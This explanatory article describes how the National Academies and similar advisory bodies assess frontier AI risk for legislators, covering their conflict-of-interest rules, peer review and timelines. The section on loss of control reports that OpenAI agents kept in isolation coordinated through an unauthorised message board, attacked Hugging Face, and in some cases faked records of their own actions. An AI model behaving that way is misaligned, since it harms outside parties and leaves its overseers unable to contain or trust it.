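# How expert advisory bodies brief legislators on frontier AI risk, and how they screen for conflicts of interest

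## Who briefs legislators on frontier AI, and what is an expert advisory body?

An expert advisory body is an organisation that appoints specialists to assess evidence for people who make public decisions. The best-known American example is the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private nonprofit with a congressional charter. The British Parliament has its own science office, and governments have set up international scientific panels on artificial intelligence (AI). Legislators turn to such bodies when a decision depends on technical claims they cannot check themselves.

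Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, put the US Congress in that position in the autumn of 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies, which build frontier AI, of "gambling with our lives", as The Straits Times reported in *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. President Trump disagreed and called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

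Members of Congress had few means of deciding who was right. One senior committee Democrat told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, that Coxon was wrong, but conceded that Congress needed "a better handle" on AI. Much of the argument moved to Coxon's motives. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, in Hindustan Times, reported that Senator Ted Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts asking whether Coxon was working with nonprofits that warn about AI. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. A policy consultant said in the same article that most politicians were hearing from an AI researcher for the first time.

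### What frontier AI is, and what legislators ask about it

These systems are called "general-purpose" to distinguish them from programs built for one task, such as reading X-rays. One frontier model can write software, answer chemistry questions and work as an agent, carrying out long chains of computer tasks with little supervision. The Associated Press noted in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that two years earlier the public knew AI mainly for looking things up and making images, whereas current frontier models solve complex multistep problems alone. The companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Newer systems will soon overtake those described in any report on the frontier.

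Legislators ask about many different AI issues. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a House subcommittee roundtable in April 2026 where members raised fake pornographic images, federal workers feeding sensitive data to chatbots, and military AI that might refuse a lethal order on moral grounds. One member asked the panel whether the country might be engineering its own destruction. Four risks come up repeatedly.

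The first is cyberattack. By the time of that roundtable, Anthropic was restricting its Mythos model to selected customers because the model could apparently get past ordinary security and break into banks and government agencies. In June, the National Academies advised that baseline cybersecurity must rise across society. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) notes that frontier systems are expanding what both attackers and defenders can do. The size of the danger therefore depends partly on which group adopts them faster.

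Biological misuse means using AI to help make a pathogen or toxin for use as a weapon. In September, Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar said they hoped to advance a bill on catastrophic nuclear and biological threats that AI makes possible. Klobuchar said the bill would require developers to work with government experts on testing their models.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot reliably stop it. Most legislators considered this speculative until the summer, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Two outside research groups, Redwood Research and Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), reviewed the episode, and MeriTalk summarised their findings in *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI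 had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some also faked records of their own actions, though the reviewers called this small-scale.

On economic disruption, Representative Dave Min told the April roundtable that he feared "a revolution on our hands" once constituents felt the effects of AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a November NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. That result is hard to interpret because it groups AI with data centers, and a voter angry about a local data center may have no view on automation.

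Outside experts can study some of these risks more easily than others. Anyone with access to a released model can test whether it finds software flaws, but the developer initially holds the record of what 1,200 agents wrote to one another during an internal test.

### Who informs them

Many people advise legislators on frontier AI. How much legislators can rely on an adviser depends a good deal on who appoints and pays the adviser, and on whether the adviser is allowed to argue for a policy.

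| Adviser | Who chooses the experts | Who pays | May they argue for a policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing witnesses | The committee's chair and its minority party | Usually the witness's own employer | Yes |
| Lobbyists and campaign groups | Companies, trade associations, donors | The same | Yes, it is their job |
| Legislative staff and research services | The member, the committee or the legislature | The legislature | Personal and committee staff may; the Congressional Research Service may not |
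| National academies | The academy | Sponsors, often government agencies | They may recommend, but not campaign |
| Parliamentary science offices, such as Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology | The office | The parliament | No |
| Executive-branch councils, such as the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | The president or a minister | The executive branch | Yes, usually to the person who appointed them |
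| Temporary commissions | Congressional leaders, often with the president | Congress | Yes, recommendations are their purpose |
| International panels, such as the UN's scientific panel on AI | Governments or the UN | Governments, the UN | Generally not |

Hearings offer the most direct contact with people who know the systems, and a committee can put them under oath. When the New York City Council did this in October, it heard former researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as senior representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. SpaceXAI, also subpoenaed, did not attend, RTTNews reported in *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026). The format's weakness is that whoever calls the meeting picks the speakers. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI more capable than people), invited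 colleagues to a private briefing on September 16. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, both prominent in warning about AI, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. They were well qualified, but a senator who doubted their conclusions would still have wanted to know who else Sanders could have asked.

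Private meetings are another problem. In 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, ran nine closed "AI Insight Forums" for senators. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg objected at the time, and in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) they complain that technology executives got extraordinary access while neither the press nor the public could assess their claims. The Senate never released a full record.

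Lobbyists and campaigners are open about wanting something, so their advice is easier to discount, though it may still be correct. The industry has spent millions of dollars on lobbyists, advertisements and events in Washington, while a new group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign in early December to halt all frontier AI development. Some organisations combine research with advocacy. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, for example, studies how to check AI systems and supports mandatory audits of every frontier developer.

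Legislative staff work for the member or committee they advise, so their loyalty is clear, but they are few and cover many subjects. The senior Democrat who spoke to Solender thought it "would be a waste" for staff to study AI at length when a select committee could do the work. Research services reduce the staff's workload. The Congressional Research Service is close to an expert advisory body, but its analysts are permanent employees of the legislature, not specialists it appoints for one question.

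Temporary commissions are at the other extreme. Congress creates each one to address a single problem, and it dissolves after reporting. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, cites two precedents, the commission that reviewed US intelligence after the Cold War and the one on the attacks of September 11, 2001. Baird sees both as responses to times when government was built for a world that no longer existed. Such commissions usually include former officials and politicians, and their members bargain over what government should do. A national academy committee has the narrower job of setting out what the evidence supports and recommending only what follows from it.

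The term "expert advisory body" covers academies, parliamentary science offices, executive councils, commissions and international panels. Each brings specialists together and issues an assessment that legislators can read, quote and compare with later events, whereas a witness at a hearing speaks only for themselves or an employer.

### The National Academies

Congress created the National Academy of Sciences during the Civil War, and President Lincoln signed its charter on March 3, 1863. *An Act to Incorporate the National Academy of Sciences* named the founding members, several of them army and navy officers, and capped the membership at fifty, a limit Congress lifted in 1870. The third section requires the Academy to "investigate, examine, experiment, and report upon any subject of science or art" whenever any department of the government calls on it. The government pays the actual expense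 of the work, and the Academy may take no fee. *Title 36* of the U.S. Code keeps these terms in nearly the same words.

The National Academy of Sciences added the National Research Council, now the operating arm, in 1916, the National Academy of Engineering in 1964, and the Institute of Medicine, since renamed the National Academy of Medicine, in 1970, according to the dates in LabX's *About the National Academy of Sciences*. They remain private, and no cabinet secretary can order a change to a report. Committees of volunteer experts write the reports with support from paid staff. The institution appoints hundreds of these committees a year, according to the National Academies' *Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence*.

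The charter requires the Academies to answer requests but gives them no steady income for doing so. Each study therefore needs a sponsor to pay for it, often a federal agency. Federal money made up nearly half of the Academies' revenue in 2024, according to Zhang (2026) in *Republican Lawmakers Suggest Cutting Off Funding for National Academies*. In 2025, the National Research Council lost more than 50 federal contracts and cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000. Its spending fell 8%, from $205 million to $189 million, and the part that covers its own work, including committee meetings and staff pay, fell 14%, according to Zhang (2026) in *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding*. In July 2026, days after the Academies published a report on climate change and extreme weather, Trump told officials to consider cutting off federal funding altogether. The Academies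 hired a lobbying firm the following month.

Their recent work on AI, as Kearney (2026) listed it in *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*, includes:

- a 2024 expert group on the responsible use of AI in research;
- *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), a consensus study, in which a committee agrees on findings, conclusions and recommendations;
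- *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a consensus study on benefits and biosecurity;
- *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid expert consultation, which is a shorter report by a few named authors.

Kearney's list includes reports on three of the four risks that legislators ask about. It includes none on loss of control, the risk behind the September alarm, but Kearney presents the list as only a selection.

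### Conflict of interest, bias and dependence on a sponsor

The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021) defines a conflict of interest narrowly. An expert has one when the outcome of the committee's work could directly and predictably affect their finances, or those of a company or other body to which they have a current tie, such as a job. For example, someone who owns $50,000 of shares in a frontier developer has a conflict on a committee considering whether such companies need a licence. The Academies stress that finding a conflict is not a judgement of the person's character. They keep the person off the committee, with a narrow exception for expertise they cannot find elsewhere.

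Bias is a strongly held view or loyalty that doesn't come from a financial interest. For example, a computer scientist with no company ties who has campaigned for years to ban superintelligence has a bias. The Academies may appoint such a person who remains open to changing position, and may add a member with contrasting views for balance.

A committee member may depend on the study's sponsor, the body that pays for it. If the Department of Energy funds a study of AI, an official who writes the department's AI policy should not sit on the committee, but a working scientist at a government laboratory often may. Pressure can also affect the institution as a whole. Randy Schekman, who chairs a current consensus study, told Zhang that the Academies' leaders had "tried to keep a low profile" to avoid antagonising the Trump administration. This is one person's account, but checks on individual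 committee members would not detect such behaviour.

The September warnings show how differently the definitions treat people with similar messages. Coxon gave up his equity when he left Anthropic. If he has no other stake, the Academies would treat his old job as a relevant relationship, which they disclose but do not consider disqualifying, and would then ask whether his views were too fixed. Amodei, who runs the company, has a conflict because of his stake in it, even though he was arguing for a slowdown that could cost it money.

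Critics often mix the categories. In April 2026 Republicans on the House Science Committee wrote to the Academies alleging conflicts of interest on the climate panel. Their evidence included panel members' work in education programmes for judges, and they also complained about private sponsors with "progressive environmental leanings". Much of this concerns bias and sponsorship. But the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of academies, warns its members in the *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* that allegations of conflict or bias may undermine a report however competent the panel.

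### Knowledge, independence and speed

A panel on frontier AI needs to know what the systems do, be independent of the companies that make them, and report before its findings are out of date, but it is hard to do all three at once.

The climate panel took twenty months from its first meeting in November 2024 to publication in July 2026, according to the dates in Zhang (2026), *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies*. A committee on AI with the same schedule would have begun work well before the Mythos model or the Hugging Face attack, and would have had to rewrite much of its report to account for them. Congress follows a different schedule, and when the House returned on September 14, it had four legislative days left before the election.

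The Academies tried a quicker format for the cybersecurity consultation. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026) was finished in months, with money from a private family fund instead of a federal agency. Two of the three have university posts and the third is at Datica Research. None lists a frontier developer as an employer or has an obvious stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. The report reflects the judgement of three people, who take responsibility for the content themselves, whereas a full committee would have had to reconcile more points of view.

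The main drawback of an independent panel is that its members know less about the companies' systems. Ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders on September 15 that Congress could not rely on the companies' "self-selected public reporting" of incidents. Their best evidence was the Redwood and METR review of agents that OpenAI had been testing internally, where an outsider sees little without the company's cooperation. A panel could save a great deal of time by appointing engineers who work on those agents, but they would be assessing their own employer's product, and many of them would own shares in the company.

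## How is a National Academies report made, reviewed and delivered?

Congress often commissions a National Academies study by writing a clause into a bill that tells a federal agency to pay for one. The U.S. Congress' *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2021) had about ten of these clauses, on subjects from GPS interference to the environmental effects of nuclear war. One of them, Section 5105, was about AI and jobs. Congress gave the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, 90 days to sign a contract with the Academies, and required a report to four congressional committees within two years. The Academies released the report in November 2024, almost two years late.

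### Setting the question

The clause in the statute is the starting point for a statement of task, the written question that the committee must answer and may not go beyond. Academies staff and board members work out this statement, a schedule and a price with the sponsor, according to the National Academy of Engineering. The executive committee of the National Research Council's Governing Board must approve the statement, often changes it, and occasionally turns a study down.

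Negotiating the statement of task is the sponsor's main chance to shape a study, and the result can differ from what Congress asked for. Section 5105 called for recommendations on how to deal with AI's effects on workers. The statement of task in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) ends with the sentence "It will not provide recommendations." The committee instead described "opportunities" for government. Legislators who want recommendations should read the statement of task while the Academies and the sponsor are still negotiating it. Under the Academies' current rules, any substantive change after that needs the approval of the Academies and the agreement of every sponsor, and Congress is usually not the sponsor.

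Those rules could also exclude some questions about frontier AI. The Academies refuse work that has a foregone conclusion, looks like advocacy or lacks a sufficient evidence base. If an agency asked whether AI systems will escape human control within five years, the Academies might decline because there is too little evidence for a consensus study. They would be more likely to accept a narrower question, such as which tests can detect an AI system deceiving its operators and how reliable those tests are.

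After signing the contract, a federal sponsor must leave the committee to work independently. Ordinary federal advisory committees are supervised by a government official who attends every meeting, approves the agenda and can adjourn the session. The U.S. Congress' *Federal Advisory Committees* (2022), the law that governs such bodies, exempts Academies committees from this supervision. However, it bars an agency from using the advice of a committee it commissioned if federal officials managed or controlled that committee, or if the Academies broke certain rules on openness and membership. When the Academies deliver a report, they must certify in writing that they have substantially complied, according to the federal regulation in FindLaw's *What does this subpart require agencies to do?* (2025). Oddly, the penalty falls on the agency that paid for the report. It doesn't apply to Congress,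 whose members could still read and quote the report.

The Academies alone choose the committee. Staff collect nominations from many sources and propose a list, which the president of the National Academy of Sciences approves provisionally. The Academies then publish the names with short biographies and take public comments for 20 calendar days, as they explain in *Provide Comments on a Project*. A rival company, a campaign group or the sponsor can point out an undisclosed tie, or object that a committee on AI and hacking has nobody who has defended a large network. The Academies then decide whether to change the committee.

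### Evidence in public, deliberation in private

A committee gathers evidence from published research, written submissions, its own investigations and meetings with outside experts. The advisory committee law requires the meetings with outsiders to be open to the public. Written material from outsiders goes into a file that anyone can ask to see.

An exception covers information that the government could withhold under the Freedom of Information Act, including classified material and trade secrets. A frontier developer could therefore brief a committee in private about an unreleased model, though the law doesn't require it to do so. If the final report contained exempt information, the Academies would publish a shortened version without it.

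Congress can do more to get the Academies information when that information belongs to the government. For the nuclear war study in the same 2021 act, Congress told the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence to give the Academies whatever they needed. For a study of future supercomputers at the nuclear weapons agency, it required timely access to information and security clearances. Section 5105 places no similar requirement on AI companies. It requires the Academies to "seek input" from the public and private sectors, so each company can decide what to share.

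Once the committee starts to discuss what the evidence means, it meets in private, without the sponsor. The Academies publish a brief summary of each closed meeting, listing the members present and the topics discussed, but drafts stay confidential. This lets members change their minds or attack a colleague's argument without an audience, and it keeps the sponsor from lobbying over specific passages. However, a legislator reading the final consensus cannot tell which sentences everyone accepted at once and which took months of argument.

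### Peer review

The Academies send a draft to reviewers only after every author has accepted it. Reviewers receive the complete text, the statement of task and a page of instructions. The committee doesn't know who they are, and their comments arrive with the names removed. The National Academies' review guidelines ask them to check, among other things:

- whether the authors have answered the whole statement of task without straying beyond it or beyond their own expertise;
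- whether evidence and argument in the report support each conclusion and recommendation;
- whether the authors acknowledge uncertain or incomplete evidence;
- whether each recommendation is aimed at a specific body with the authority to act on it;
- whether the authors identify conclusions that rest mainly on value judgements or their own collective opinion, and give reasons for them;
- whether the tone is impartial and the authors have considered other viewpoints.

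Reviewers judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound, and do not have to agree with the findings. An economist who expects AI to cause mass unemployment can approve a report that forecasts mild effects if the committee has argued its case properly.

The committee must then respond in writing to every comment, including those it rejects. One or two outside experts, called monitors, read the responses and the revised draft and decide whether the committee has adequately addressed the criticism. A monitor can ask for more revisions or recommend the report for sign-off, and the Academies' Office of Peer Review makes the final decision. The institution may run extra internal checks on some material, such as original data analysis, classified information, legal questions and the wording of titles and summaries. After sign-off, the committee may make only minor editorial corrections.

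Reviewers delete their copies and may not discuss their comments, even after publication. The Academies publish the reviewers' names with the report, but never the comments, the committee's replies or the earlier drafts. Reviewers can therefore criticize a prominent colleague's work bluntly without being publicly linked to a particular comment. But outsiders can't check whether the process worked, so legislators wouldn't find out if a monitor had accepted a weak answer to a serious objection. Reviewers do not see the final draft and the Academies do not ask them to endorse it, though readers may take the printed names as an endorsement.

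This kind of review is good at catching overreach. If a committee asked to describe AI's effects on employment writes that Congress should tax automation, any reviewer can see from the statement of task that it has exceeded its instructions. Reviewers can also catch unsupported claims, such as a prediction about the whole economy based on one experiment in a call centre, because the claim and its evidence both appear in the report.

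Review is much weaker when the important evidence isn't public. Before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a committee could have written that no developer's agents were known to have attacked another company during internal testing, and reviewers outside OpenAI would have had no reason to object. Reviewers can push a committee to admit that its evidence is incomplete, but they can't supply what is missing. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* did admit to gaps in its evidence. It described growing secrecy about how companies build their best systems, and noted that firms such as LinkedIn and ADP hold workforce data that government agencies would struggle to collect.

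Recruiting reviewers from the companies helps a little. The front matter of that report lists Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, among its nine reviewers. Someone in that position may recognise a false statement about frontier systems, but they are probably bound by confidentiality to their employer, and the committee could not cite evidence that only the reviewer had seen.

Clark had also briefed the committee in July 2022. Two other reviewers briefed it later that year, as did Daron Acemoglu, one of the two people who oversaw the review, according to the National Academies' list of presentations. This broke no rule, because the guidelines require only that reviewers are not the authors, and few people know both AI and labour economics well. But the committee drew on those presentations for its starting assumptions, so a third of the reviewers were checking a report they had helped to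 inform. They might have been slower than an outsider to question its premises.

### Release and briefings

When the committee members and the Academies' officials have all signed off, the report goes to the sponsor and the public. The sponsor pays for the work and helps write the question the report addresses, but gets no chance to suggest changes to the report.

Committee members usually brief the sponsor and congressional staff around the time of release. Staff can ask what a finding means for a particular bill, but the report's text is already final. Congress sometimes requires briefings. The 2021 act required annual ones from an Academies roundtable on climate and security, but Section 5105 required only a report and a public copy. The two co-chairs of the AI and work committee later presented their findings at a public webinar, Stanford University's *National Academies Report on Artificial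 Intelligence & The Future of Work*.

The Academies keep old reports on their website and do not revise them when the science changes. To update the findings, they do a new study. They correct small factual errors soon after publication, and label the corrections. An administration that dislikes a finding therefore cannot have it quietly edited. But someone who downloads a report on frontier AI two years after publication will read about obsolete systems, perhaps without realising it.

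### The timetable of "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work"

The AI and work study shows how long this can take. Its main dates come from the report itself, Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021) and Blatt's (2024) press release, *U.S. Should Build Capacity to Rapidly Detect and Respond to AI Developments*.

| Date | Stage of the study | AI at the time |
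|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2021 | Congress approves the act containing Section 5105 | GPT-3 writes fluent text, but most people have never used a language model |
| About April 1, 2021 | Deadline for the NSF contract | Little change |
| July 6, 2022 | First outside presentations | Programmers have begun using AI coding assistants |
| December 7, 2022 | Last listed presentations | ChatGPT is one week old |
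| January 1, 2023 | Deadline for the report | ChatGPT is spreading quickly |
| March 2023 | Committee meets in person | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| Roughly December 2023 to spring 2024 | Committee writes or updates its concluding chapter | Google has recently announced Gemini |
| November 21, 2024 | Release | The newest models work through problems at length before answering, and some can operate a computer |

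The drafting date is an inference from the concluding chapter, where the committee described GPT-4 and Gemini as products of "just over the past year". That description fits only the months after Google announced Gemini in December 2023.

The study took almost 47 months from the act to release. No outside expert spoke to the committee for the first 18 months, during which the task, funding and membership were settled. The Academies seem to have opened the project promptly, since they gave it a 2021 code. The presentations took another five months. The text about Gemini was written between eight and twelve months before publication, and that time had to cover any remaining drafting as well as review, revision and editing.

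Nine of the eleven outside speakers addressed the committee before ChatGPT was released. If the committee had met its deadline, it would have reported a month after the release, with almost no evidence about how people used ChatGPT at work. The delay let the committee treat ChatGPT as the turning point it was. An earlier Academies panel, which reported on technology and the workforce in 2017, did not foresee how quickly language models would arrive, as the later committee acknowledged in its introduction.

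Even so, the description of AI was out of date on the day of release. The committee's most striking example of what AI could do was GPT-4's score at the 88th percentile on a law school admission test, and GPT-4 was by then 20 months old. OpenAI had released its first "reasoning" model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The following month, Anthropic released a model that could use a computer by moving the cursor and typing. The committee's finding that language models "fail to reason correctly" was still true of many tasks, but developers had just found a new way to improve models' reasoning.

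Other findings didn't depend on any particular model. The committee wrote that productivity gains might not reach most workers' wages, that the effects on jobs would depend on institutions as well as technology, and that the government needed much faster data on how firms were using AI. It also declined to give a single forecast. In its concluding chapter, it cited some estimates that AI would roughly double annual productivity growth, from about 1.4% to 3% or more, but stressed how uncertain the size and timing were. A legislator could use most of this in 2026. A committee on loss of control would find it harder to write findings that don't depend on particular models, because a large part of its question is what current systems can do.

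### The 2026 cybersecurity consultation

The consultation on AI and cybersecurity by Bliss and colleagues followed a much shorter process. It was published on June 24, 2026, with a public webinar the same day. Funding was already in place because the family of the pharmacologist Philip Needleman had given the National Academy of Sciences $20 million in April 2025, part of it for urgent advice (National Academies, *NAS Receives $20 Million Gift from Family of Philip Needleman*, 2025). The resulting initiative aims to report in "weeks to a few months" (National Academies, *Rapid Response to Emerging Science, Engineering, and Medicine Challenges*).

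The project page gives no start date, but Nadya Bliss, one of the three authors, said in an interview for ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026) that Anthropic's Mythos model appeared while they were working. Anthropic was already restricting access to Mythos in April, so the authors had probably started by then, at least ten weeks or so before publication. Allowing for some work before Mythos appeared, a reasonable guess is that the project took three to six months.

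The report's central judgement is that AI will favour attackers in the near term and could favour defenders later. An attacker needs to succeed only once, and AI can reduce the number and cost of the steps needed to find a flaw, write code to exploit it and trick an employee. Defensive work is harder to speed up because much of it involves people and old equipment. A hospital that learns of a flaw, for example, has to check the alert, coordinate several teams and repair the system without interrupting care.

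Bliss and colleagues also found that there is no widely accepted way to measure how good AI systems are at attack or defence, or how this changes over time. Without agreed measures, a panel can tell Congress that the danger is rising but not how fast, and legislators will struggle to judge whether a new law has reduced it.

They doubted that policy should rely on restricting access. Limiting who can use the best models, or controlling exports of the hardware that runs them, might give defenders some time, but such limits are unlikely to last as similar capabilities spread, partly through models that anyone can download. They put more weight on making systems resilient by using AI to continuously look for flaws, fix them and respond to intrusions. They argued that defenders should eventually have an advantage here because defenders can see inside their own networks. That argument is plausible,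 but they acknowledged that incentives often discourage organisations from paying for the improvements it depends on.

### What the faster format leaves out

The cybersecurity consultation went through peer review under the Academies' guidelines, which cover any product. Bliss and colleagues name the five outside experts who commented on the draft. Susan Curry of the University of Iowa, a co-chair of the committee that runs the Academies' review system, oversaw the review. As with a consensus study, the reviewers did not endorse the conclusions or see the final draft.

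The National Academies' 2021 conflict-of-interest policy applies to committees that develop findings, conclusions and recommendations. The consultation had three authors instead of a committee, and its statement of task excluded formal findings, conclusions, recommendations and policy advice, so the policy as written did not apply. The openness rules in the advisory committee law did not apply either, because they cover committees working under an agreement with a federal agency, and a private fund paid for the consultation.

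The Academies may still have asked the authors about their finances, and the Academies have separate policies for some other activities. But neither the 2021 policy nor the advisory committee law required the Academies to publish the authors' names in advance, invite objections or disclose recent ties. Paul England, for example, is a former distinguished engineer at Microsoft Research, as Galvin mentioned in the press release. If England had joined a consensus committee on the same subject, the Academies would have had to find out when that job ended, and probably to disclose it formally if he had held it within the past five years.

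| | AI and work study | Cybersecurity consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Committee of ten | Three experts |
| Sponsor | NSF | Needleman family fund |
| Time taken | Almost 47 months from the act | Probably three to six months |
| 20-day public comment on members | Compulsory | Optional |
| Open meetings with outside experts | Compulsory, with exceptions | Optional |
| Outside reviewers | Nine | Five |
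| People overseeing the review | Two | One |
| Whose position it represents | The National Academies' | The authors' |

The last row matters when a legislator quotes the document. The difference is easy to miss because the Academies' own press release attributes the advice to "a new rapid expert consultation from the National Academies".

Outside input was also less visible. The authors thanked several people for advice, including an engineer at Google, a computer scientist at Berkeley and the head of Texas Cyber Command, and discussed the work with an Academies forum on cyber resilience. Readers have no record of what these advisers said. In a federally funded consensus study, the public could normally have watched those experts speak and asked for copies of any papers they brought.

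Even the quick version came too late for some decisions. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on June 2. Two days later, a House subcommittee held a hearing on how frontier models were changing cybersecurity. One witness was Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association founded by frontier developers (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Members did not yet have the Academies' assessment when they heard this testimony.

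Bliss would like the Academies to produce rapid assessments continuously, alongside longer studies. The International AI Safety Report, a multinational review of the evidence, already issues updates between its main editions. Rapid assessments are difficult for the Academies because a quick report on a contested subject needs at least as much protection from conflicts of interest as a slow one. A consultation on whether Congress should license frontier models would attract far more suspicion than one on cybersecurity.

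But the conflict checks do not seem to make consensus studies slow. In the AI and work study, the public comment period took 20 days out of almost 47 months, while a year and a half passed before the first presentation. The consultation probably saved most of its time because it already had funding and only three people had to agree. The Academies could keep both advantages and still publish the authors' names and interests for comment. If they had done so for the cybersecurity consultation, and had stopped all other work during the comment period, it would have come out in mid-July.

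## What does it mean for a report not to advocate?

A report that doesn't advocate presents evidence, and sometimes options or recommendations based on it, without campaigning for an outcome. Three practices fit this description, and people often confuse them. Suppose Congress asks a panel whether frontier developers should have to tell the government about serious incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

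A panel that only summarises evidence would describe the known incidents, how they came to light, and what happened in industries, such as aviation, that already report incidents. If it set out options, it would also compare voluntary reporting, compulsory confidential reporting and compulsory public reporting, with the likely costs and effects of each. If it made recommendations, it would choose one and explain why the evidence supported it.

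A campaign group might publish a report that makes the same recommendation as an advisory body's report. But the group usually chose its position before looking at the evidence, may leave out evidence that doesn't support it, and will keep pressing for the policy afterwards.

### How the National Academies recommend without advocating

Neither of the two Academies reports on AI described earlier made formal recommendations. But many consensus studies do recommend actions to Congress or an agency, even though the Academies refuse work that looks like advocacy.

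The National Academies' stated principles reconcile making recommendations with not advocating by focusing on how a committee reaches its advice. The National Academy of Sciences' *NAS Council Policy Statement on Objectivity, Independence, and Excellence* defines objectivity as grounding advice in facts, evidence and impartial analysis, and independence as freedom from undue influence by sponsors, donors and other interested parties. A committee can meet both definitions and still recommend a law, but it can't start with a foregone conclusion, and the evidence in its report must support what it recommends. The National Academies also avoid sponsors that people may see as advocates for a particular outcome.

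The Academies say they will avoid projects that would require value judgements, but almost any recommendation involves one. A committee that recommends compulsory incident reports has decided that catching more incidents is worth the cost to companies. The Academies' reviewers check that authors identify conclusions resting on value judgements, which implies that some reports contain them. The Academies probably tolerate modest value judgements and avoid questions that are mostly about values. They would rather advise on how developers should report incidents than on whether to ban superintelligence.

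This doesn't suit everyone in Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes two criticisms from 2006. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University said that many members "do not want to be told what to do" and would prefer a trustworthy account of their options, with the pros and cons of each. Peter Blair, who ran a division of the Academies, told a House committee that the Academies were less well equipped to weigh policies involving value trade-offs, on which a committee may never agree. Congress once had an agency for that job, the Office of Technology Assessment.

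### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because members felt outmatched by the executive branch's experts. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, and the chair alternated between the two chambers. OTA's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996), which covers its final year, opens with a dedication to this board. Committee chairs could request studies, including on behalf of the minority party's senior member. OTA had about 140 permanent staff for most of its last decade and hired many contractors. It produced about 750 assessments and other documents.

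The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) gave Congress options and no recommendations. The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* describes a case from 1980, when Congress was considering a bill to make manufacturers put chemical markers in explosives so that police could trace bombs. The manufacturers said the markers were expensive and ineffective. OTA found that the markers could help police but raised real concerns about safety and cost, and it set out the trade-offs of each course Congress could take. Congress sided with the manufacturers, but it had OTA's analysis and did not have to rely on their claims alone.

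OTA could still be blunt about facts. In 1983, when the Reagan administration wanted to give more officials lie-detector tests, OTA concluded that the tests detected stress but couldn't reliably show whether lying had caused it. Congress temporarily blocked the expansion.

Some conservatives never trusted OTA. A 1980 book accused it of echoing Senator Ted Kennedy's views. In 1984, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's independence and quality controls but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit Reagan's planned missile shield. In 1988, Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's missile work "pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, later said it had been clear to OTA that the technology wouldn't work as claimed, "so they said so".

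Speed was another common complaint. A full assessment often took 18 months or longer, and some came out after Congress had made its decision.

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink the government. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an article from the time, reports that the Senate Republican Policy Committee thought the Congressional Research Service could take over many of the duties of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Representative Ron Packard, who argued for closure in the House, conceded that OTA had "done a good job" but said that other agencies did the same things. Amo Houghton, a fellow Republican, tried to move most of OTA's staff and money into the Congressional Research Service. His attempt failed, and Congress paid only for an orderly shutdown.

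### Did neutrality protect it?

Avoiding firm stands on policy probably helped OTA for a while. One early director whose plans Congress disliked lasted less than a year, according to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019). John Gibbons, who later ran OTA for most of its existence, avoided controversy where he could. By the early 1990s, a joint study by two Washington think tanks found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible, largely because it didn't take firm policy positions.

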